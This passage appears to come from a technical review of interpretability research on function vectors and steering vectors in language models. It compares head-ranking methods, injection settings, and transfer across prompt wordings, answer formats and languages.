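They also found a way to predict where function vectors would work. For each task, they added up the indirect effects of the 20 heads with the largest effects. Function vectors did well on tasks with a high total, such as capitals, and badly on tasks with a low total, such as detoxification. Their explanation is that no small group of heads carries the behavioural tasks. With so few tasks, the correlation is only suggestive, and the injection layer also mattered. Moving the function vector from a third of the way through the model to the middle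 raised average performance on the behavioural tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers raised it by up to 21%. On the precise tasks, every change of position made performance worse. Function vectors therefore did badly on the behavioural tasks partly because they were added at a layer better suited to the precise ones.

### Whether the model or the recipe fails

An injected vector may do nothing because the model has no compact representation of the task, because the recipe failed to collect one that exists, or because the injection put a good vector in the wrong place or at the wrong strength. The 2025 replication gives a rough estimate of how many failures come from the settings. With default settings, 53% of the pairs stayed below half of five-shot accuracy, compared with 24% after the search. Changing only the number of heads and the strength therefore removed more than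 half of these failures, although some of that improvement is due to the luck described above.

The search still relied on patching to rank the heads. Two newer methods rank them differently.

The deviation ranking of Adler and colleagues starts from a vector for each head $h$ in layer $\ell$,

$$r^{\ell h} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[z^{\ell h}_{X}\big] - \hat z^{\ell h}$$

where the first term is the head's average output at the final colon over the task's prompts, and the second is its expected output at a colon, which they estimate from a large body of text. Heads with the longest $r$ rank highest. The vector $r$ can also replace the head's raw average when they build the function vector, so there are two choices to make, which heads to use and what to add up. They tried all four combinations on six tasks, with the same injection layer and strength throughout. These are the zero-shot accuracies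 in Gemma-2-2B:

| Task | Patching heads, raw average | Patching heads, deviation | Deviation heads, raw average | Deviation heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

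The two rankings shared only two or three heads out of ten, and neither was better overall. On capitals, the heads from one ranking scored 91% and those from the other scored 1%. On French, the raw average of the heads chosen by patching scored zero in Gemma-2-2B, while the other method reached 38%. Anyone who had tried only the standard recipe would have concluded that the model has no usable vector for translating into French.

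In GPT-J, the two rankings shared four to seven heads out of ten, and their accuracies tied. Different methods seem to find many of the same heads in this model, which may help explain why the early results looked so consistent.

Combining the methods usually gave the best result for a task, for instance using patching to choose the heads and deviations to build the vector. But the best combination varies by task, and nobody can yet predict it before running the test.

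The other new method comes from Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*. Patching needs a separate run of the model for every head. Relevance propagation needs one run forward and one backward, in which it takes the model's score for the answer and divides it among the components that contributed to it, layer by layer. Pham and colleagues built their vectors from written instructions instead of demonstrations. In each instruction they marked the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city", and scored each head by

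$$\rho^{h} = \sum_{j \in J} \max\big(\mathcal{R}(A^{h}_{S,j} \mid y),\,0\big)$$

Here $J$ is the set of marked words, $A^{h}_{S,j}$ is head $h$'s attention from the last token to word $j$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the share of the answer's score that the method assigns to that attention. A head ranks highly if it attends to the words that name the task and that attention contributes to the answer.

The tests covered more than 40 tasks on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion), with 20 attention heads per vector. Relevance propagation gave higher average accuracy than patching in every comparison, by up to 19 percentage points, and was about 500 times faster. The two methods mostly chose different heads, and capitalisation and translation worked to a meaningful degree only with the heads that relevance propagation chose.

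However, these results used one set of heads for all tasks. When Pham and colleagues chose a separate set for each task, patching did about as well. So patching can find good heads for translation in these models, and it did worse earlier because the scores were averaged over tasks. But averaging can't explain the Gemma result above, where the patching heads failed on French even though the researchers had chosen them for that task alone.

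They also changed the injection by putting each head's average output back where that head's output normally goes, instead of summing the heads' outputs and inserting the sum at one layer. This raised accuracy in every comparison, by up to 16 points, and removed the need to choose a layer. It may be the more useful of the two changes for anyone worried about results that depend on picking the best layer.

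Their list of failures suggests that strict scoring accounts for some of the apparent unreliability. Of 41 wrong answers on antonyms, they judged that 26 were either synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" where the list had "evil", or the beginnings of possible antonyms. Counting those as correct raises accuracy to 96%. Scoring can also hide failures. As an example of successful steering towards English-to-Spanish translation, they show the model responding to "I love Yellowstone National Park" with "Me too!" and then some questions in Spanish. The vector changed the language, but the model didn't translate the sentence.

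Researchers have not settled on how many heads to use. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used 100 heads for its function vectors in Llama 3.2 3B, five times as many as Pham and colleagues used in the instruction-tuned version of that model. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applies the method to models that take images, accuracy peaked with 6 to 12 heads and fell as more were added. Extra heads can add noise, and according to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), some of the heads that respond to the task make the right answer less likely.

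Training the vector is another way to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the extraction method. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (Kang, Wu and Lu, 2026) started from an extracted function vector and adjusted it using about 20 word pairs. The model was better at completing word pairs that share a relation with the adjusted vector than with the original. The later layers could therefore use a better vector than extraction had supplied, so the original shortfall came at least partly from the extraction method.

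But training can find a vector that works well when injected and that the model never produces by itself. The better vector's success therefore doesn't show that demonstrations trigger it, and it can't settle whether demonstrations reliably produce a task vector. This limitation hardly matters if the goal is to compress a prompt.

In very small models, the limit may be the model itself. When Adler and colleagues injected a deviation vector for capitals into GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, the model named a capital city on all 120 test queries but almost never the right one. With the raw average, it never named a capital. Yet given five demonstrations in the prompt, the same model averages 73% accuracy across capitals and four other simple tasks. Both extraction methods missed whatever links a country to its own capital, and GPT-2 small may never encode that in a single vector.

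### Newer open models

There is little evidence on the models people use now. The 36 models in the large replication date from 2024 or earlier. Adler and colleagues, writing in September 2026, ran their main injection tests on GPT-J and Gemma 2. The newest model in the relevance study is Qwen3, from 2025. No one seems to have run a replication of similar size on open-weight models from 2026 yet.

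The closest thing to such a test is *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), which patches the attention heads of Gemma-4-26B one at a time. The model has to choose between two options, one of which matches an example by the relation between its parts. Most heads had almost no effect on the choice. A few accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the two largest effects were in layers 12 and 28. Switching off the three most important relational heads also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, more than switching off three random heads, both in this model and in the 31-billion-parameter version.

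This looks more like GPT-J than Mistral and suggests that localisation hasn't disappeared in newer and larger models. But the experiment moved single heads' outputs between two full prompts. It didn't build a vector and inject it into a prompt without examples, so whether function vectors work in Gemma 4 is still unknown.

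## Moving a vector between different wordings of the same task

The replications changed the model and the extraction settings but not the wording of the task. Todd and colleagues injected vectors into 20 other templates but extracted them all from a single template. Nadaf extracted a vector from every template and tested it in all the others. The study covers 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). Each task has eight templates, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in all.

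Each task has eight templates, two in each of four styles: ordinary sentences, symbolic notation, questions and formal statements. No two tasks share a template, and every template contains a word or phrase that identifies its task, such as "antonym" or "capital". None of the templates changes the answer format or the language, whereas other studies do so with multiple-choice and French prompts.

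### One pair, step by step

To move a vector from "The opposite of X is" to "antonym(X) =", the procedure goes like this:

1. Take 15 words. For each, write five antonym pairs in the first template ("The opposite of hot is cold"), then the new word without its answer, and record the residual stream at the last token.
2. Record the stream again for the same 15 words without the five pairs ("The opposite of big is").
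3. Subtract the second average from the first. This gives one vector for each layer recorded.
4. Write 50 test prompts in the second template, such as "antonym(fast) =". Add the vector to the stream at the layer it came from, let the model generate five tokens, and count the answer as correct if the expected word appears anywhere in them.
5. Repeat with other layers and strengths, and keep the best accuracy.

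For comparison, the same vector is also inserted into 50 prompts that use the template it came from. On base Llama it scores 90% there, while the vector from "antonym(X) =" scores 60% in its own template.

### How much accuracy the move costs

These are the results on base Llama for the nine tasks where vectors averaged at least 10% in their own templates. The last column is the average over all 56 pairs.

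| Task | Prompt alone | Five demonstrations | Vector, own template | Vector, other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 76% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plural | 45% | 88% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Country to capital | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Capitalise | 7% | 86% | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 49% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
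| Synonym | 20% | 58% | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| First letter | 17% | 26% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

Most vectors lose little when the wording changes. Across the tasks that passed the 10% threshold, the average loss was between 2 and 6 percentage points in all six models.

English to Spanish is the clear exception, and the drop in accuracy understates the loss because the prompt alone already scores 56%. The vector adds about 27 points in its own template and fewer than 10 in the others, so it loses about two-thirds of its benefit, while the antonym vector loses none.

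Results for the same task also sometimes differed greatly between models. Vectors for hypernyms (broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog") scored 8.5% in base Llama and 90.2% in base Gemma. With five demonstrations in the prompt, Llama scored 9% and Gemma 92%, so the vector did about as well as the demonstrations in both models. Llama's low score therefore reflects a failure of in-context learning on this task, or of the scoring, and is weak evidence about the vector.

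The capitals task in base Mistral follows the same pattern, with 24% for the vector and 18% for five demonstrations. That is surprisingly low for such an easy task, and the scoring or Mistral's tokenization may partly explain it.

Instruction tuning raised the vectors' accuracy by an average of 21 points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. Da Silva and colleagues found no such benefit for hidden-state task vectors, although both methods read the whole residual stream.

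### Style made no detectable difference, but wording did

Nadaf found no sign that a vector works better in templates that share the style of its prompts, as it should if it carried that style as well as the task. In base Llama, mean accuracy was 42.4% when vectors were moved between templates of the same style and 43.8% between templates of different styles, and the difference was not close to significant in any model.

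The test isn't very sensitive, though. It pools tasks with accuracies from near zero to near 100%, and the published statistics for base Llama imply a standard error of about 4 points. A shared style could still raise accuracy by about 6 points without the test detecting it.

Templates within the same style can also behave very differently. "The capital of X is" and "X's capital city is" are both ordinary sentences, but vectors from them scored 86% and 22%, respectively, in their own templates. In the symbolic style, "capital(X) =" scored 34%, while "country_capital: X →" scored 88%. Function notation scored below the task's average in ten of the twelve tasks.

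Word order may matter too. In four tasks, the worst template was one that begins with the query:

| Task | Worst template | Its accuracy | Best template's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "X has the opposite meaning of" | 10% | 92% |
| Country to capital | "X's capital city is" | 22% | 88% |
| Plural | "X in plural form is" | 16% | 100% |
| Capitalise | "X in uppercase is" | 0% | 90% |

The pattern doesn't hold for every task, and it was observed in only one model. Still, a small rewording can determine whether the procedure works, even if the vector captures an instruction independent of style, as Nadaf concludes.

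### Weak vectors or difficult prompts

Nadaf attributes failed transfer to weak source vectors rather than incompatible templates. A vector's accuracy in its own template correlates strongly with its accuracy in other templates, with $r$ between 0.80 and 0.93 depending on the model.

This is probably right for some of the failures, but the correlation is weaker support than it seems because it pools all the tasks. In base Llama, for example, plurals are easy in most templates, while reversing the letters of a word is hard in all of them. Such differences between tasks would produce a high correlation even if the source template made no difference within any one task. A better test would compute the correlation separately for each task.

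Weak source vectors also can't by themselves explain a gap between the two averages. Each of the eight vectors is the source in seven of the 56 pairs, so if every vector worked as well in other templates as in its own, the two averages would be equal, however weak some vectors were. The average over the pairs is lower only if some vectors lose accuracy when moved to another template.

For English to Spanish, Nadaf attributes the gap to weak vectors from a few templates, but some of the strong vectors probably lost accuracy in other templates too, as they would if the templates were partly incompatible. Five of the eight vectors scored at least 90% in their own templates, and the others scored 56%, 72% and 80%. If the five strong vectors had kept their full accuracy in other templates, the three weaker ones would have had to average about 22% there to bring the overall average down to 65.6%.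 That is far below the 56% that the prompts score with no vector.

On the plural task, six templates scored 100% with their own vectors, while "X in plural form is" scored 16% and "plural(X) =" scored 60%. For the average across templates to reach 88.7%, the pairs that involve either of these two templates must average at least 75%. So either their vectors work well in other prompts, or vectors from other templates work well in these two prompts, or both. A low score in a vector's own template can therefore come from a weak vector or from a prompt that responds poorly to any vector. Comparing each vector's average across all templates with each template's average across all vectors would show which is the cause.

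### What the receiving prompt already supplies

The main limit on Nadaf's conclusion is that the receiving prompt already specifies the task. For example, "antonym(fast) =" is clear without examples. A vector that raises accuracy on that prompt may therefore be supplying something other than the antonym relation, such as a tendency to give a short answer immediately.

The results for capitals make this plausible. With demonstrations, Llama gets 84% of the capitals right, so it can produce most of the answers. Without demonstrations, it can continue "The capital of France is" with "a city on the Seine" and use up its five tokens. A vector that only discouraged such continuations would raise the score a lot, and it would transfer easily between wordings because each one already specifies the task.

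The extraction method makes this more likely. "The opposite of" appears both in the prompts with demonstrations and in those without, so the subtraction removes much of what those words contribute. What remains is whatever five examples add to a prompt that already names the task. (The paper also contains a description of the method in which the second set of prompts has incorrect demonstrations. Subtracting those would remove more of the answer format and less of the relation.)

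Across the 12 tasks, zero-shot accuracy also correlated with how well the vectors worked, at 0.73 to 0.87 depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. That is surely true, but it would also be true of a vector that does little more than make the model answer promptly.

Nadaf's earlier pilot study is consistent with this. On the same base Llama model, its capitalisation vectors scored exactly 0% in their own templates, compared with 41% in the larger study. The pilot reused the same prompt formats for different tasks, including bare pairs such as "hot ↔ cold", while the larger study used templates specific to each task. Other details may also have changed, so the comparison only hints that the new prompts explain part of the difference.

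Todd and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. Their antonym vector made GPT-J produce antonyms about half the time even after a sentence that asked for a synonym, so a function vector can carry a relation that the prompt doesn't supply. But they built their vector from selected attention heads, and in their templates, which didn't name the task, zero-shot accuracy reached only 40%. Nadaf's higher figures may come from the newer models, the different extraction method or the more helpful prompts, and we can't separate these explanations by comparing the two studies.

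Nadaf's baselines are the prompt alone and the prompt with five demonstrations. A vector from the wrong task would be a useful addition. If the plural vector also raised accuracy on "The capital of France is", much of the transferred effect would be a general increase in the model's tendency to answer.

The scoring is also generous because each accuracy is the best over at least 128 settings (16 layers and eight strengths on Llama), tested on 50 words. This search can hide a loss in transfer, because if a vector needs twice the strength in a new template, the search can select that strength. It also weakens Nadaf's finding that steering almost never pushed a task's accuracy below the zero-shot level. Among so many settings, at least one will usually have almost no effect, so the best accuracy is unlikely to be much below that level.

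Second, an answer counts as correct if the expected string appears anywhere in the output. In the first-letter task that string is a single letter, which can appear by chance in three tokens of text. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 78% on this task with the vector and 38% with five demonstrations, but it's hard to know how much of either figure is due to chance.

### Why similarity didn't predict transfer

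If two templates produce nearly the same vector, it seems that moving one vector into the other template should work well. Nadaf tested this with a regression, which in effect fits

$$\text{accuracy} = b_{\text{task}} + c \cdot \cos(v_{\text{source}}, v_{\text{receiving}})$$

where $b_{\text{task}}$ is a separate baseline for each task and the cosine compares the vectors extracted from the two templates. The baselines alone explained between 40% and 59% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points, from 51.2% to 52.3% in the instruction-tuned Llama. The coefficient $c$ was positive in all six models but small, so a cosine higher by 0.1 went with an accuracy only 1 to 2 points higher.

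The pilot study had found a correlation of −0.572 between cosine similarity and transfer in base Llama, so more similar vectors seemed to transfer worse. The pilot had only three tasks, and the vectors for two of them, capitalisation and reversing the sentiment of a sentence, did almost nothing even in their own templates. These vectors were also very similar to each other, probably because they contained traces of the prompts' format and little about the task. The antonym vectors were less similar and worked 57% of the time. Pooling the tasks therefore combined high cosines and almost no accuracy with lower cosines and moderate accuracy, which produced the strong negative correlation. Within the tasks, the correlations were only −0.152 for antonyms, −0.099 for capitalisation and +0.253 for sentiment.

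This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data vanishes or reverses within the groups. With 12 tasks, most of which had working vectors, the pooled correlation shrank to between −0.199 and +0.126, depending on the model.

The regression is good evidence that cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Judging by the number of data points, Nadaf counted each pair of templates once per layer, but the formula has no term for the layer. At a layer where injection never works, every pair fails, however similar the vectors are. Those failures add variation that cosine similarity can't predict, and they may hide a relationship at the layers where injection works.

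The cosines may also have varied too little to predict much. By the paper's counts, between 59% and 90% of the comparisons had a cosine above 0.80, depending on the model. These high values alone are not strong evidence that the vector is stable across wordings, because every vector includes whatever five demonstrations add to a prompt regardless of the task. Without the cosines between vectors for different tasks, we can't tell how much of the similarity comes from the task.

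### Different directions with similar average effects

Vectors that point in quite different directions can also have similar effects. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it would accept a change to its goals.

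For each behaviour, they made seven steering vectors from the same questions, varying whether the prompts included an instruction, five worked examples or an answer already filled in. Each vector was the difference between the average activations for and against the behaviour. The test prompts always had the same format, so the experiment varied only the prompts used to make the vectors.

All seven types of prompt moved the model towards the intended behaviour on average, and none was clearly best, even though the cosine similarity between their vectors was as low as 0.07. Sampling noise doesn't explain the low values, because two vectors from the same type of prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with 200 or more training questions.

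However, wording explains only some of the difference. Braun and colleagues read the activations at the answer token when the prompt included a filled-in answer, and at the last token of the question when it didn't. The model computes different things at these two positions, so the vectors should differ even if wording has no effect. Among the prompts without a filled-in answer, the cosines were still only 0.32 to 0.44. But these prompts differed in whether they used an instruction, examples or both, which is a much bigger change than rewriting "The capital of X is" as a question.

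*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that geometrically distinct vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. A successful transfer therefore can't show that two wordings trigger the same vector.

In Braun's experiment, the averages were similar, but the effect varied a lot between questions. For about a third of them, adding the vector made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. This is partly because Braun used one layer and one strength throughout, whereas Nadaf searched for the best ones. A small shift in probability often leaves the answer the same, so these figures don't mean that a third of the answers changed.

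Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares the effects of the seven vectors across behaviours and across individual questions. Their effects across behaviours were highly correlated, often above 0.8, so a behaviour that was easy to steer with one vector was usually easy to steer with the others. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative, so two vectors with the same average effect can help on different questions. Nadaf's accuracies are averages over 50 words, so task vectors from two templates could likewise both score 74% on antonyms while failing on different words.

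### Reading a vector without injecting it

The logit lens can convert a task vector into words by applying the model's final conversion to tokens at an earlier layer. Nadaf found that even some vectors with over 90% accuracy converted into meaningless tokens, so unreadable output is not evidence that a task vector is missing. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, injection also worked although the lens rarely found the correct answer at any layer of the unmodified zero-shot run. It is less clear that the answer was hidden from the lens in these cases. For capitals in base Llama, the best template's vector produced the answer 88% of the time, yet even after injection the right token was among the lens's top ten in at most 7.8% of cases. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token, so either the answer must usually have started later in the five-token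 output, or the lens results were checked for the wrong form of the token. The lens is also unreliable in early layers, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes, and many of Nadaf's vectors worked best there. A small trained network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so a reading can also fail because of the decoder's limits.

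## Comparing vectors across answer formats and languages

*Causality ≠ Invariance*, by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, tests whether function vectors stay the same when the answer format or language changes. These changes are larger than rewording a prompt, which usually leaves the answer unchanged. For example, the answer to both "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =" is "cold", but the answer to a multiple-choice question about the same pair is a letter, and the answer to a French version is "froid".

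The study covers seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tense and plurals. Each relation appears in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English with four lettered options. Each combination of relation and format has 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The researchers ran them on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

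They built a separate function vector for every prompt and ranked the heads by patching effects averaged over all three formats, whereas Todd and colleagues had used only open-ended English prompts. Their published comparisons of vectors use only five heads in the larger Llama and one in the smaller.

### Finding heads that respond to the relation

Patching ranks a head by how much its output changes the answer. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, ranks it by which prompts give similar outputs. To score one head:

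1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Make a second list with a 1 for every pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair, ignoring the format.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

Take four prompts, one open-ended and one multiple-choice for antonyms, and the same for plurals. They make six pairs. Here are invented similarities for two heads:

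| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Plural open, plural choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Antonym choice, plural choice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open, plural choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Plural open, antonym choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

In head A, the two pairs that share a relation have the highest similarities. The rank correlation between head A's similarities and the column of ones and zeros is 0.83, the highest possible here when all six similarities differ. Head B's outputs are most similar for prompts in the same format, and its correlation is exactly 0. In the real study, each head's score comes from about 550,000 pairs.

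The concept vector for a prompt is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. It is computed like a function vector made from one prompt, except that the heads are chosen differently.

### Nearly perpendicular vectors for the same relation

In the larger Llama, function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt. Function vectors from the same question type had a mean cosine of 0.90, even though most pairs had different relations. Concept vectors had a mean cosine of 0.55 within a question type. They also carried some information about format but grouped mainly by relation.

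Changing the language had a smaller effect. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier paper on the same two Llama models, found that function vectors from open-ended prompts grouped by relation in both languages, but this grouping disappeared for multiple choice. It used 100 heads for the larger model, so the later result probably doesn't depend on using only five heads. Concept vectors for the same relation had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

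The function vectors might group by format simply because the model is about to write a letter in one format and a word in the other. To test this, the researchers removed the letters and had the model answer with the word itself, but the vectors still grouped by format.

A multiple-choice question also puts the answer in the prompt, so the model has to compare the options and pick one, whereas with an open-ended question it has to produce the word itself. In the earlier paper, the function-vector heads were especially sensitive to this difference, so switching to multiple choice changes part of the computation as well as the appearance of the prompt.

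But not every relation had a stable concept vector. Opiełka and colleagues looked for vectors for "previous" and "next", using known lists such as weekdays and made-up sequences in which the model had to find the item before or after a marker. The vectors grouped by the type of list or by whether the items were words or letters. The method can therefore fail to find a stable vector even for a relation that is easy to describe.

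The top five function-vector heads and the top five concept-vector heads had no head in common in any of the four models. This rules out the idea that the most causally important heads are also the most stable ones. However, the sets are not unrelated. These are the overlaps for the top 100 heads, with the number that two random sets would share:

| Model | Heads in both sets | Expected by chance |
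|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | about 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | about 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39 | about 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13 | about 2 |

### What the low cosines leave open

Nearly perpendicular vectors can still share a component for the relation. Suppose that every function vector is the sum of two parts,

$$v = r_{\text{relation}} + f_{\text{format}}$$

and that all the parts are perpendicular to one another. Let each relation part have length 1 and each format part length 3. Every vector then has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10. Two vectors for the same relation in different formats have only $r$ in common, so their cosine is 1/10, or 0.1. Two vectors for different relations in the same format have only $f$ in common, so their cosine is 9/10, or 0.9.

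These are head B's similarities in the table above, and they look a lot like the published result. But in this example, the relation part is identical in both formats. The format part dominates the cosine because it is much longer than the relation part.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* argues that a shared representation of the relation should be detectable by cosine similarity, but raw cosines would reveal it only if it made up a large part of the vector. A better test would subtract each format's average vector over the seven relations before comparing. In the example, this removes $f$ completely, and the cosine between the two formats rises to 1. In a real model, the cosine might stay below 1 because the relation part could also change direction with the format.

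The relation is present within each format. Three heads in the larger Llama ranked in the top ten for all three formats. When the researchers compared only multiple-choice prompts, these heads' outputs grouped by relation.

### The "salty" example

To test how the vectors affect answers, the researchers wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two English-to-French translations and a query. Without intervention, the models tend to answer in French. The researchers added a vector to the stream at the last token and measured how much the probability of the English answer changed.

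For the query "salty", the larger Llama gives 49% to the beginning of "salé", its French translation, and 2% to "sweet". These are the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, after adding an antonym vector:

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
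| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The French-derived function vector therefore carried the antonym relation and also pushed the output towards French. The multiple-choice vector mostly promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter, and "sweet" was not among the five tokens it promoted most.

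(The paper's sample multiple-choice prompt already ends with an opening bracket, so a vector read there should promote a letter. The vectors may have come from the token before the bracket.)

Across the relations and models, function vectors usually gave the largest gains when they came from open-ended English prompts. Their gains were often much smaller when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors gave smaller gains that depended less on the source prompts.

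The researchers also compared the model's next-token distributions after adding vectors from different formats. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was lower for concept vectors, which means their effects were more alike across formats. This similarity could partly reflect weak effects, because two vectors that do nothing produce identical distributions. But weak effects can't explain the "salty" results, where the concept vectors had large effects.

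The scaling of the vectors may also have put function vectors at a disadvantage. The published settings list one multiplier per model, either 10 or 15, chosen for the best average effect across formats on antonyms. In the earlier paper, concept vectors worked best at ten times their natural strength and function vectors at their natural strength, although the function vectors there summed many more heads. If a large part of a vector encodes format, multiplying the vector by 10 could easily obscure the relation.

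Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, so they would fail the test that established task vectors in 2023. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already shows, while the prompt seems to determine the form of the answer. For example, when the researchers wrote the ambiguous prompts in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts promoted the Spanish antonym.

### The same heads with different outputs

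Ordinary patching takes a head's output from one format and puts it into a scrambled prompt in the same format, which might favour heads tied to that format. The researchers therefore repeated the patching between formats in the larger Llama. The table gives the average indirect effect of the strongest head, and how many of the five strongest heads were also among the five original function-vector heads:

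| Output taken from | Patched into | Strongest effect | Heads in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

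None of the top five concept-vector heads appeared in any row. When patching into open-ended prompts, the same few heads have the largest effects whatever the source format, so the heads stay largely the same while their outputs change. The evidence is weaker for patching into multiple-choice prompts, where all the effects are tiny and the ranking may be mostly noise.

The second row matters most for the question of a shared relation. A single head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by 23 percentage points on average, so the output probably carries some information about the relation that an open-ended prompt can use.

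It also fits the bracket result. Patching replaces one head's output at its natural strength, and the other heads still supply the open-ended format. The "salty" test added the outputs of several heads, including the format information they carry, at many times their natural strength.

The transfer is very lopsided, since open-ended outputs barely improved performance on multiple-choice prompts. Knowing the relation may not help much unless the model also compares the options and finds the matching letter. Scrambled multiple-choice prompts may also have left little room for improvement.

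Other counts suggest that the set of heads changes somewhat. Six of the top ten heads for multiple choice were not in the top ten for either open-ended format. In the earlier paper, adding French and multiple-choice prompts to the patching for antonyms left 89 of the top 100 heads unchanged. This overlap may overstate stability, because if effects in multiple choice are small, including them barely changes an average dominated by open-ended prompts.

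The follow-up study *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) complicates the claim that concept-vector heads have no causal role. The researchers gave 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters a pattern task, such as continuing AAABAAA with B. They switched off heads in order of rank and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off the same number of random heads.

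Switching off concept-vector heads hurt performance more than switching off random heads in all 17 models. The average extra drop peaked at 20.7 percentage points, with about a fifth of the model's heads off. For function-vector heads, it peaked at 42.6 points, with an eighth of the model's heads off. Concept-vector heads therefore contribute to performance, but less than function-vector heads do. With so many heads switched off, the two sets probably overlap a lot, so some of the drop may come from heads in both.

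### Vectors shared between languages

Translation tests more directly what a vector encodes about language, because the target language is part of the task. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They injected each vector into zero-shot prompts for 120 English words and checked how this affected the correct translation in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

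Every vector moved the correct translations up the model's ranking of possible next tokens in all ten languages. Six to eight of the top ten heads, depending on the model, were the same for all the translation directions compared. Removing the vector's direction from the stream lowered the translations in the ranking and changed accuracy on 11 general benchmarks by no more than 3 percentage points.

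These vectors therefore seem to encode translation in general more strongly than any one target language. This fits the poor results for translation out of English in Da Silva and colleagues' replication, since a vector that promotes translations into many languages at once won't reliably produce the French word.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a similar effect with ambiguous prompts. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the answer towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts. The vectors may carry a general signal for a foreign language, while the French words in the prompt determine which one.

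However, a higher rank is much weaker evidence than a correct answer. Laiyk and colleagues note that a token that rises from rank 10,000 to 5,000 is still far from the top. In their Llama model, the vector raised the probability of the Spanish word for "password" by 21 percentage points, while the words in the next three languages gained half a point or less. In Gemma, the gains were more even, and the largest was for an Italian word, although none of the vectors came from Italian.

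The vectors also promoted English words, such as "laptop" for "notebook" and "kale" for "spinach". Some of the gain may therefore come from making the model write something related to the query. Injecting an antonym vector for comparison would show how much of the gain comes from this.

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, kept the answers in English and changed only the language of the text. The models had to label the emotions in sentences in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. Function vectors from the five languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

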